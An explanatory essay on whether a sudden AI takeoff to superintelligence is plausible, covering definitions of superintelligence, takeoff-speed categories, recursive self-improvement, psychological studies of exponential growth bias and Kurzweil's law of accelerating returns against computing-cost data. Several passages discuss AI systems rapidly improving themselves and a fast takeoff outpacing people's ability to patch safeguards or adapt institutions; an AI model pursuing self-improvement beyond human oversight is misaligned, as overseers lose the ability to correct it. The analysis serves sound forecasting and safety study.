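# Whether a sudden takeoff to superintelligence is plausible, and what exponential growth in computing says about it

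## What superintelligence and a sudden takeoff mean

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. In writing about artificial intelligence, "takeoff" means the transition from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence. A sudden takeoff, also called a "fast takeoff" or "hard takeoff", takes months or less. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, and people still disagree about whether it is plausible. Some people who expect superintelligence, most famously the inventor Ray Kurzweil, argue that others dismiss rapid change because they picture progress as a straight line, while computing has grown exponentially.

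Much of the disagreement is over what the words mean. Two people can expect the same events in the same years and still disagree about whether to call them sudden, or whether the resulting machine counts as superintelligent.

### "Most fields", "practically every field" and "all"

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", with social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity among the fields he lists. He left open whether the intellect is conscious and what it runs on, which could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. His *FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998) uses "greatly outperforms" instead of "much smarter", which shifts the definition towards what the intellect can do.

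His book *Superintelligence* (2014) has two further wordings. In the first, the machine exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains" of interest. In the second, it does so "across many very general cognitive domains". The computer scientist Yorick Wilks quotes and criticises the second wording in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019).

These phrases set different standards. If human intellectual work were divided into a hundred fields, "practically every field" and "virtually all domains" would allow perhaps three or four exceptions. "Many very general domains" requires fewer domains, though each has to be broad. Wilks explains that the word "many" is needed because machines have long outdone people in narrow domains, from arithmetic to chess. "Most fields" is a looser paraphrase. A machine could meet it by leading in fifty-one fields, even if it lagged in teaching, diplomacy and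 running a laboratory.

More than thirty years before Bostrom, the statistician I. J. Good used the term "ultraintelligent machine" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In his words, such a machine "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a definition the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge reproduces in *Technological Singularity*. Good infers that such a machine could design still better machines, because designing machines is one of the intellectual activities. The inference depends on the word "all". If the definition said "practically every", AI research could in principle be one of a few exceptions, and if it said "most", AI research could easily be one of many. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would very probably be good at building AI, but anyone who argues from his definition to a runaway process has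 to add the separate premise that AI research is one of the fields in which the machine is ahead.

Both definitions compare the machine with a single person. Bostrom says companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, because they are not intellects and because a single human brain does much better than they do in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The bar therefore seems to be well below the combined ability of humanity. The 2014 book sets a higher bar for the end of a takeoff. Katja Grace, who summarised the book for an online reading group, describes its growth curve in *Superintelligence 6*. Machine intelligence passes the human level, later passes the level of human civilisation as a whole, and then reaches "strong superintelligence". That end point is further away than a machine that beats every individual,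 so an estimate of how long a takeoff will last means little unless we know which end point its author has in mind.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. His example is a brain emulation, a software copy of a human brain, on fast hardware. In the passage reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), an emulation running at 10,000 times the speed of a brain would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day, since a millionth of a thousand years is just under nine hours. In his 1998 paper and its later postscripts, Bostrom called such a mind a "weak superintelligence" and reserved "strong" for one that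 is also functionally superior to a human mind.

Wilks objects that speed alone cannot be enough, since fast calculators have existed for decades and no one considers them intelligent. But the emulation is, by hypothesis, a whole human mind running faster. His stronger objection is that someone with a superfast mind would still turn the pages of a telephone directory at the speed of ordinary hands.

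A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" (EA Forum, *Collective superintelligence*). One example might be a well-organised firm staffed by millions of copies of one human-level AI. Existing corporations come closest, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?*, but Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than present human groups. Greater numbers help when work can be split into parts, which is a different advantage from greater speed. In an example from Grace's notes in *Superintelligence 5*, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side are only a little faster than one.

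EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". The usual comparison is with animals, and such a mind would surpass people roughly as people surpass dolphins. In an experiment described in Bostrom's 1998 paper, researchers divided a pool with a net and let a dolphin learn to work a mechanism that released fish on both sides. They then moved that dolphin across the net and put a second one beside the mechanism. On average, the second dolphin took as long to learn it as the first had, so Bostrom concludes that dolphins have no language for passing on the trick. It is hard to see how quicker dolphins, or a thousand more of them, would make up for the lack of language.

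Bostrom also holds that each form could, over time, develop the technology for the others. Wilks finds this odd because AI has improved through theories, algorithms and larger capacity, not through faster processors alone. But a fast mind in Bostrom's sense would use its speed for research, which produces theories and algorithms. The claim's weakness is that "over time" could mean a week or a century.

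### A machine that excels only at mathematics

Suppose an AI system in 2026 can prove theorems that the best mathematicians can't, but is unreliable at other tasks, such as understanding what a client wants or keeping track of a long project. Is it superintelligent?

A system that surpasses humans only in mathematics is plainly not superintelligent by Good's definition. It also fails Bostrom's "practically every field", since his list includes general wisdom and social skills. "Most fields" gives no stable answer, because the result depends on how fields are counted. The system falls far short if mathematics is one field in a hundred, but gets closer to a majority if combinatorics, algebraic geometry and every other branch count separately. The stricter definitions are less sensitive to how fields are counted, and counting differently can't make the system meet Bostrom's, because it would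 still lack the other abilities he names.

"Outperform" also has no clear meaning when performance is erratic, because none of the definitions specifies which attempt to count. In mathematics, one good attempt in fifty may be enough if someone can check the proofs and discard the failures, but in surgery the worst attempt matters a great deal.

Such a lopsided machine also makes it hard to say when a takeoff begins, because it doesn't reach "human level" in every field at the same time. By the time its weakest field reaches the human standard, it will be far above people in many of the others. A commenter in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* similarly argued that a machine with superhuman speed and resources, lacking only the quality of human thought, would surpass humans as soon as it gained that quality. A takeoff dated from that point would look extremely short, largely because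 most of the progress came earlier. A system well short of superintelligence could still help to set off a takeoff if its talent for mathematics carried over to AI research.

### How long a takeoff takes

CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Centre for AI Safety, separates "timelines" (how long until advanced AI arrives) from "takeoff speeds" (what happens once it has). Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that is very little evidence about how quickly change would follow once such a machine appeared.

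Bostrom's book sorts takeoffs by duration. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not rule out a slow one. Other writers divide the scale differently. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, defines a "soft" takeoff as one that lasts years or decades and a "hard" takeoff as one that lasts minutes, days or months. CeSIA counts a takeoff of months or years as slow.

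| Source | Slow or soft | Moderate | Fast or hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's 2014 book | decades or centuries | months or years | minutes to days |
| LessWrong | years or decades | no such category | minutes, days or months |
| CeSIA | months or years | no such category | days or even hours |

A two-year takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition, soft by LessWrong's and slow by CeSIA's. Bostrom's categories skip from days to months, so they don't cover a takeoff of three weeks. In the ordinary sense, a sudden takeoff is one that takes months or less, which includes his fast category and the short end of his moderate one.

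The length of a takeoff matters because it determines what people can do while it is happening. Today, when users find a way around a language model's safeguards, its developer can patch the next version. CeSIA points out that in a fast takeoff there may be no next version that people can safely modify. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the same concern about laws and institutions, which rely on deliberation and slow trial and error.

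### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount every year, and exponentially if it gains the same percentage. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the doubling time of world GDP at about 25 years, or about 2.8% growth a year. Modest differences in doubling time soon lead to large differences in total growth. Bostrom noted in 1998 that computing power would grow a thousandfold in ten years if it doubled every twelve months. If it doubled every eighteen months, the figure he gave for Moore's law (the long-running trend towards more powerful chips), it would grow only about a hundredfold in that time.

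Exponential growth can be very fast, but its percentage rate stays constant, which limits how sudden a takeoff it can produce. A human-level AI whose software never improved would still get faster if its hardware doubled in speed every eighteen months. Bostrom observed that a few doublings would turn it into a weak superintelligence. Four doublings would take six years and make it think sixteen times as fast as a person. The 10,000-fold speed in his later example would require a little over thirteen doublings, or about twenty years. Neither transition would be sudden. If the doubling time itself shrinks, from a year to a month and then to a week, growth is super-exponential, and the transition could be much shorter.

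### Three senses of "sudden"

People who call a takeoff sudden may mean that it is short in calendar time, that it breaks with the earlier trend, or that the rate of progress keeps rising. The most dramatic stories include all three, but they don't have to occur together.

A takeoff can be short even if progress is steady. *Why might we expect a moderate AI takeoff?* sets out an imaginary timetable in which computers are as smart as rats in 2020, chimpanzees in 2035 and a "village idiot" in 2050. They match the average human in 2054 and Einstein in 2055, and by 2060 they are as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond the village idiot. The pace from the village idiot onward is constant, since each of those two equal distances takes five years. The computers pass through the human range quickly because it is narrow. If the timetable ran twenty times faster, with nine months from rat to chimpanzee,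 they would go from the average human to superintelligence in under four months without any acceleration.

A break with the trend does not necessarily make a takeoff short. If superintelligence lies 100 points above human level on some agreed scale and AI gains two points a year, a new training method that adds 20 points overnight would be equal to ten years of ordinary progress. Specialists would call this jump a discontinuity, but the remaining 80 points would still take forty years at the old pace. CeSIA's historical example of a discontinuity is the nuclear weapon, which raised explosive power in a single leap.

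Growth can keep speeding up without a short takeoff or a break in the trend. If the ability of AI systems doubled in 25 years, then in 20 and then in 16, the growth rate would rise throughout, but the three doublings would take 61 years and a forecaster could extend the pattern. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects something like this on a much shorter schedule. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his view that world GDP will double over a four-year period before it ever doubles over a one-year period. He calls this a slow takeoff, and CeSIA adds that he compares it to the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed.

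Evidence for a sudden takeoff in one sense may therefore not be evidence for it in another. A year of very rapid AI progress is relevant to how short a takeoff might be, but it does not by itself show that progress is accelerating, let alone that AI is causing the acceleration.

### Self-improvement, and how to measure progress

The usual reason to expect a rising rate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design better AI systems, which then contribute more. An intelligence explosion, Good's phrase, is recursive self-improvement strong enough to make AI progress accelerate sharply. Weak loops of this kind are common, so the strength of the loop matters. Grace gives an example in *Superintelligence 6*. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, its staff would benefit too, but they may spend only 0.5% of their working hours on searches. That would save 0.05% of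 their time, so the next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. Google's search engine is far from what Bostrom calls "crossover", the point at which a system's own actions drive most of its further improvement.

Progress in AI has two main technical inputs, training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to make a model. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little calculation a method needs to reach a given level of performance, so it doubles when a new method needs half as much. Effective compute is the product of the two. If training compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold.

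The resulting capabilities are harder to measure. Researchers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with agreed scoring. A benchmark stops registering progress once systems solve nearly all of it, and one made of mathematics problems would reveal none of the weaknesses of the lopsided machine described earlier. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The time horizon, from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, such as 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. A time horizon that doubles at regular intervals is growing exponentially, however short the intervals are. If the growth rate were rising, the doubling time would shrink.

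## How people misjudge exponential growth

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argued that most long-range forecasts rest on an "intuitive linear" view of progress. An exponential curve looks almost straight over a short stretch, and people remember the recent past best, so they assume that the current pace of change will continue for the next ten or even hundred years. In a talk that Long Now's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005) summarises, he illustrated this mistake with the Human Genome Project, which was scheduled to take fifteen years. Ten years in, its many sceptics thought events were proving them right, but the project finished on time.

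The claim that people misjudge exponential growth usually comes with a second claim, that technology grows exponentially. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil recalls a Nobel laureate who said that nobody would see self-replicating nanoscale machines for a hundred years. Kurzweil agreed that they were a hundred years away at the current pace, but replied that the pace doubles every decade, so they were only 25 calendar years away. (Ten years at twice today's pace, ten at four times and five at eight times add up to a hundred.) The laureate may well have made the psychological error of overlooking that the pace could rise, but the 25-year figure comes entirely from the claim about technology. Psychologists can test the first claim without knowing whether the second is true, and they have been doing so since the 1970s.

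### Guessing how a series continues

In 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first experiment on how people judge exponential growth, according to Levy and Tasoff's *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016). Participants saw five yearly values of an index, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and predicted its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct answer is roughly 22,000. The legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct value and two-thirds gave less than a tenth, which in this series would be under 2,200. Researchers call this underestimation exponential growth bias. Critics have since found serious flaws in the 1975 study, but people also underestimated exponential growth in later experiments with quite different designs.

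If participants had extended a straight line through the last two values, which rises by 93 a year, they would have reached 613. Wagenaar and Sagaria fitted a different rule, which Timmers and Wagenaar restate in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977). Where the true series is y = e^(bx), people extrapolate as if it were y = (αe^(βb))^x. β is the share of the true exponent that a person takes into account, and α reflects how willing the person is to give large numbers. Both equal 1 for someone who perceives the growth correctly. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and about 0.04 when they saw a graph.

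In the series above, b is 1, so a person with β = 0.20 and α = 1 multiplies by about 1.22 each year instead of 2.72 and ends up near 400. With the β typical of graphs, the multiplier is 1.04 and the answer is about 180. Both answers are lower than the straight line's 613, but they come from using too small a multiplier rather than from adding the same amount each year. When participants extrapolated one year at a time, they used the same multiplier at every step, so the increases they predicted kept getting larger. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), infer that people apply the correct rule with the wrong parameters.

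Timmers and Wagenaar also gave 35 students in Utrecht series that fall exponentially, with 30 seconds for each problem. In a series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, the correct prediction five years on is 3. The students did much better than people do with rising series. The best quarter of them were about right, and the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. Many kinds of growth can be restated as decline. Population growth, for instance, means less land per person, and inflation means less petrol for a dollar.

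This result counts against the literal version of Kurzweil's claim. A straight line through the last two falling values drops below zero within a year, so anyone who projected lines would have overestimated the decline, but most of the students underestimated it.

More data points did not help either. Wagenaar and Timmers divided 128 psychology students in Leiden into groups that saw the same stretch of growth in different detail. Some saw three values (3, 20, 148) and others saw seven (3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148). Estimates from three values were about three times as high as estimates from seven, and therefore closer to the truth. Wagenaar and Timmers favour the explanation that people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring values, which look smaller when the values are closer together. If this carries over to technology, someone who follows AI every week may be more surprised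 by where it stands in three years than someone who checks once a year. It is far from certain that it does, since the students had twenty seconds per problem and no stake in the answer.

Jones (1984) disagreed with Wagenaar's model, arguing in *Perception of inflation* that people perceive exponential growth as polynomial, like the square or cube of the elapsed time. A quantity that grows as a square gains more every year, but its percentage growth keeps falling. In both models, people notice that the growth is speeding up but underestimate by how much.

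### Compound interest

Levy and Tasoff found many more people who actually treated exponential growth as linear. They recruited 569 members of a US household panel, gave them a week to answer questions online and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use calculators, spreadsheets or advice from friends. One question was about an asset that starts at $100 and grows by 10% per period for 20 periods. Someone who ignores compounding adds $10 twenty times and answers $300, but the correct answer is about $673.

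Levy and Tasoff used ten such questions to estimate an accuracy score for each person, from 0 for ignoring compounding altogether to 1 for handling it correctly. A third of the participants scored 0 and only 4% scored 1. The median was 0.53, which in their model corresponds to an answer of about $375 to the question above. Three-quarters of the sample got the interest for a single period exactly right, so ignorance of percentages does not explain these scores. The scores were also unrelated to education. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), a majority of participants likewise expected retirement savings to grow linearly over 40 years.

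Levy and Tasoff's results may differ from Wagenaar's because the participants were shown different information. Wagenaar's participants saw numbers that rose by larger and larger amounts, while Levy and Tasoff's were given only an interest rate and had to work out the growth themselves. Kurzweil's straight line therefore seems to describe a sizeable minority of people exactly and the others more loosely.

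In 2009 the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman linked the bias to household finances. As Levy and Tasoff describe it, the pair used a question from the 1977 and 1983 rounds of a US government survey. The question gave respondents a debt and a one-year plan of monthly repayments and asked for the interest rate. Some 98% answered too low, so the error isn't confined to students who have to guess quickly. People who made larger errors had more short-term debt relative to their income, saved less, held less of their wealth in shares and had lower net worth. Their measure was a single question with no reward for accuracy, but Levy and Tasoff found much the same with a better one. In Levy and Tasoff's data, going from full neglect of compounding to full accuracy is associated with 55–90% more accumulated assets, after controls for income, education and age. These are correlations, and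 people with savings may simply get more practice with interest.

### Which corrections worked

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies conducted with American participants in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants estimated the number of US COVID-19 cases on each of the previous five days. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

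In the second study, some participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine cases growing at a steady pace, and that US cases were in fact doubling every three days. Their estimates followed the true curve more closely, although part of the bias remained. In the third, participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days ahead. One group answered straight away. The other worked up to the answer in five three-day steps, and its final estimates were 173% higher. Both the warning and the step-by-step method also increased support for social distancing.

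Earlier researchers had found the bias very hard to correct. Lammers and colleagues suggest that the personal threat and constant news coverage made people more willing to learn. If so, the same warning about something like computer chips might be less effective.

Graphs only sometimes help people judge exponential growth. Levy and Tasoff showed 185 of their participants a chart of how $100 grows at the relevant interest rates, and it had no effect on their answers. The scale of the chart seems to matter a lot. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, had 521 people extrapolate scatterplots, and found that they extended linear trends precisely but underestimated exponential ones. A logarithmic axis, on which each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, helps because it turns an exponential curve into a straight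 line, which people extend well. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants who looked at epidemic curves gave estimates that were far too low with ordinary axes but close to the right values with logarithmic ones.

Stating growth as a doubling time has a similar advantage. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* includes a question about how long it will take for 974 infected people to become a million. One version gives the growth as 9% a day and the other as doubling every 8 days. These describe the same growth, but only the second lets a reader find the answer by counting doublings. Ten doublings multiply 974 by 1,024, giving nearly a million after 80 days.

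### How steady growth can look sudden

Suppose an AI ability is at one thousandth of the level at which it would become useful, and doubles every four months. It reaches about 3% of that level after 20 months, half after 36 months, and all of it after 40. Roughly half of the rise comes in the last four months, though the growth rate is the same throughout.

Now imagine a forecaster who checks the ability every four months and draws a straight line through the two latest readings.

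| Months since the start | Share of the threshold | Time left, by straight line | Time actually left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | about 20 years | 20 months |
| 28 | 13% | about 4½ years | 12 months |
| 32 | 26% | about 2 years | 8 months |
| 36 | 51% | about 8 months | 4 months |

In sixteen months, the forecast falls from twenty years to eight months, even though the doubling time stays the same. Someone who had measured the doubling time at the start would have been right all along, but the forecaster would have good reason to think that something extraordinary had happened, perhaps that AI had begun to improve itself.

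Kurzweil's example is the internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s without the general public noticing. A decade later it again quadrupled in two years, from 20 million to 80 million nodes, and the effect was conspicuous. On this view, a technology that seems to appear suddenly has often been growing for years at a level too low to matter to most people.

In November 2026, the economist Noah Smith wrote on his blog Noahpinion that AI's leap in mathematics, from failing at addition to solving problems beyond all human mathematicians combined, took three years and "is not counted as an intelligence explosion". Smith slightly understates what AI could do at the start. The writer Dwarkesh Patel, whom he quotes, says more carefully that a model in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Patel contrasts this with the recent solution, in 88 hours, of one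 of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Even so, few people in 2023 would have called this change gradual if they had heard about it in advance.

Smith says everyone in the debate agrees that AI capabilities are improving at a steady, rapid rate, and he points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. If so, the leap in mathematics may be largely a threshold effect. Most of a proof is of little use, so a system can improve for a long time before it solves a new research problem. Progress in mathematics may instead have sped up. Patel thinks AI improves unusually fast where it can practise thousands of times on questions with checkable answers, which would mean it improves faster in mathematics than in other fields. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the two explanations, because showing whether the doubling time shrank would require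 measurements from the years in between.

Smith adds that economies have thresholds too. A technology such as electricity becomes worth adopting in a line of work once it is useful enough there, and the productivity gains then come quickly and soon stop. He calls these episodes "little local Singularities". They are sudden for the people whose work changes, and they can happen without the technology itself improving any faster.

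### What follows for a takeoff

Many people reject the idea of a sudden takeoff because it sounds absurd. The experiments are a good reason to distrust that reaction. If people can't foresee how the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 will continue, even with the numbers in front of them, then their sense that AI couldn't change so much in a few years is weak evidence. They would probably feel the same about a correct forecast.

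People could show the same bias about a forecast that was wrong, so the bias is not evidence for a takeoff. It also doesn't explain the doubts of people who have other reasons for them. Smith summarises the technologist Ramez Naam's case against an imminent intelligence explosion: AI still automates only short pieces of research, each increase in capability yields less of a speed-up than the last, and progress shows no sign of accelerating. Someone who understands compound growth perfectly can still believe all of this, so saying that humans think linearly doesn't answer Naam's arguments.

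In all of Wagenaar's problems, the experimenters chose an exponential series and told participants to assume that it would continue. Timmers and Wagenaar asked for predictions "if nothing will stop this decreasing trend", and Wagenaar and Timmers specified that the process "goes on uninhibited". With real technology, by contrast, people disagree mostly about whether the trend will continue.

COVID-19 shows how much the assumption of continued doubling can matter. Lammers and colleagues report that the US had about 200,000 cases by the end of March 2020. Eleven more doublings at three days each would have produced 410 million cases by early May, more than the US population. Participants who learned to expect doublings were right about March, but they would have been badly wrong about May if they had kept extrapolating, because growth slowed. The experiments don't help us determine which technologies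 will keep growing exponentially and which are about to slow.

Even where exponential growth continues, a rising growth rate needs a separate argument. Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of exponential thinking, seems to have seen the difference. In the 2001 essay, he said that the coming change would involve no mathematical discontinuity and would appear abrupt only from a limited human perspective. According to Long Now's summary of his 2005 talk, he noted that fellow believers in a technological singularity thought him rather conservative because he expected a soft takeoff rather than a sudden, or hard, one.

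If linear intuition were the main source of error in AI forecasts, most of them should turn out too cautious, and some have. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts about AI, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Unlike Wagenaar's students, these experts know the field and have time to think. Exponential growth bias could be the reason, but so could professional caution or a belief that some obstacle would soon slow progress, and we can't tell which from the forecast results alone.

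Other forecasters have made the opposite error and expected progress too soon. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and Kurzweil told his 2005 audience that computers would disappear into clothing, bodies and buildings by 2010. "AI 2027", a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes AI taking over more and more of AI research as progress speeds up. When the authors later graded its early predictions, they found that progress had been slower than they expected. They are unlikely to have erred by assuming linear growth, since the scenario was about acceleration.

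These records do not cancel out, because the forecasters were predicting different things. An expert can be too cautious about next year's benchmark scores while a scenario puts the date when AI will speed up its own development too early. Both errors would be likely if AI progress were fast but had accelerated less than the boldest forecasters thought it would. A forecaster who knows about exponential growth bias will be suspicious of a straight-line projection, but still needs data to tell how fast the quantity is growing and whether its doubling time is getting shorter.

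## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and its record

Kurzweil had data for computing, at least. In the 2001 essay, he plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculators and computers, from the machines that tabulated the 1890 US census to the personal computer he used to dictate the essay. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but his line bent upwards, so he concluded that computing was growing exponentially and that the growth rate was also rising. He called this pattern the law of accelerating returns and applied it to all technology and even to biological evolution.

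### What the law claims

The law combines several claims, and some are much better supported than others. The least controversial is that technology builds on itself. Engineers designed the first computers on paper, then used those computers to design better ones. That is a reason to expect further improvement, but not at any particular rate.

Kurzweil also claims that each method of building computers, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve. It improves slowly, then rapidly, then levels off as it nears its limits, and another paradigm takes over. He counts integrated circuits as the fifth paradigm, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a selection of his essays, gives the example of vacuum tubes, which engineers shrank during the 1950s until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. By then transistors already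 had a market in portable radios and were ready to replace the tubes.

Kurzweil argues that the S-curves of successive technologies add up to exponential growth in computing per dollar, even though no single technology keeps growing. He also claims that the doubling time shrinks. This claim matters most for a takeoff, because growth with a fixed doubling time is only exponential. By his figures, computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

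The extension to all technology is the easiest part to reject, because exponential improvement is common but some technologies don't improve at all. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three sources of energy. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive, and coal costs about what it did in 1890.

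### How he derives it

The essay's mathematical supplement begins with two quantities. V is computing power per dollar, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that

V = C₁W and dW/dt = C₂V,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. (He writes the second equation as an integral.) Substituting one into the other gives dW/dt = C₁C₂W, so knowledge grows at a constant percentage rate and computing power grows with it.

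Kurzweil's model produces exponential growth because it assumes that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people already know. If new knowledge instead became harder to find in proportion to the existing stock, the equation would be dW/dt = C₂V/W. Since V/W is constant in his model, knowledge and computing power would grow linearly. Kurzweil does not defend his assumption against this alternative. He does say that V = C₁W is conservative, because innovations usually multiply computing power instead of adding to it.

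To get a double exponential, he adds N, the amount spent on computation, and assumes that it also grows exponentially. Now dW/dt = C₂NV, and the growth rate of knowledge is C₁C₂N. If knowledge grows by 10% a year and spending doubles every decade, the growth rate will be 20% after ten years and 40% after twenty. The solution is

W = W₀ exp[(a/g)(e^(gt) − 1)],

where a is the initial growth rate of knowledge and g is the growth rate of spending. The solution Kurzweil prints is different. It simplifies to an exponential of t², in which the growth rate rises by the same amount every year. This seems to be a slip in the algebra, since his assumptions do lead to a double exponential.

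We can therefore test the model by checking whether computing per dollar improves at a faster percentage rate when spending on computation rises.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted figure is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. It rests on the same estimate as his reply to the Nobel laureate, that the pace of progress doubles every decade. If we credit each decade with the pace it reaches at its end, the century contains

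10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress.

If the pace rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years. The 25 years in that reply come from the same shortcut, and with smooth growth they would be 30. These corrections are small compared with the effect of changing the doubling time. If the pace doubled every 15 years, the century would contain about 2,200 years of progress, and if it doubled every 20 years, about 900.

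The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that such growth is unsustainable. He considers Kurzweil's statement that progress equal to the twentieth century's would next take fourteen years and then seven, "and so on". If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, after which progress would be infinite. A pace that doubles every decade doesn't have this consequence, because the intervals shrink but their sum has no finite limit. Progress worth twenty years at today's pace would take about 12.6 years, then 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4. Bess is still right that the result is hard to believe, since the year 2100 alone would have to bring a thousand years' worth of progress.

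It is also unclear what a "year of progress" is. Kurzweil estimates the pace of progress from how long milestones took. Primitive cells took billions of years to evolve, the body plans of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Early tools such as the wheel took tens of thousands of years, while the World Wide Web spread in a few years.

Someone has to choose the milestones, and people remember more of the recent past. If a historian picks one great event from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, and so on down to ten years ago, each gap will be a tenth as long as the one before, whatever actually happened. A historian who did the same in 1500 would have found history speeding up towards 1500. In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil answered this objection by plotting fifteen lists of milestones from different sources, which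 showed much the same acceleration. That rules out his having picked events to suit himself, but all fifteen compilers were modern people who could share the same bias. Some of the acceleration is surely real, as technology did change more slowly in the year 1000 than it does now, but the lists aren't enough to show that the pace doubles every ten years rather than every thirty.

### Two centuries of computing costs

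Computing speed and price have units, so they provide a better test. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) collected data on 253 devices and compared them with a person calculating by hand, who takes about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and about 80 to multiply them. By 2006, computers were 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion times as powerful as that person, depending on the measure.

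Nordhaus estimated how quickly the cost fell in each decade, and Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the estimates to 2022. They looked separately at CPUs (the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers) and GPUs (the graphics chips now used for AI). Their results, converted into doubling times, are as follows.

| Period | Doubling time of computing per dollar | Source |
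|---|---|---|
| before 1945 | more than a century | Nordhaus |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years | Nordhaus |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years | Nordhaus |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years | Nordhaus |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years | Nordhaus |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years | Nordhaus |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years | Nordhaus |
| 2005–2015 | CPUs 3.4 years, GPUs 2.1 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–2022 | CPUs 21 years, GPUs 3.7 years | Coyle and Hampton |

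The two studies are not fully comparable, because Nordhaus priced whole machines and Coyle and Hampton priced chips. The 21-year figure is also an average over four benchmarks, and the cost rose on one of them. On the two that measure how much work a chip does in a given time, CPUs doubled every six or seven years.

Growth in computing has been very roughly exponential since the Second World War, but the doubling time has not shrunk steadily. Nordhaus found a sharp break around 1944, with almost no improvement in cost before it, whereas Kurzweil has a doubling every three years from 1910. Part of the difference may come from Kurzweil's choice of 49 famous machines. Progress slowed in the 1970s, sped up in the 1980s and slowed again after 2005. Kurzweil wrote his essay near the end of the fastest twenty years in the table.

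Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, give Kurzweil more support. They studied storage, bandwidth, calculating speed and the cost of each, using only the record-setting technology at each date. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. In all six, they could reject a constant doubling time in favour of a shrinking one.

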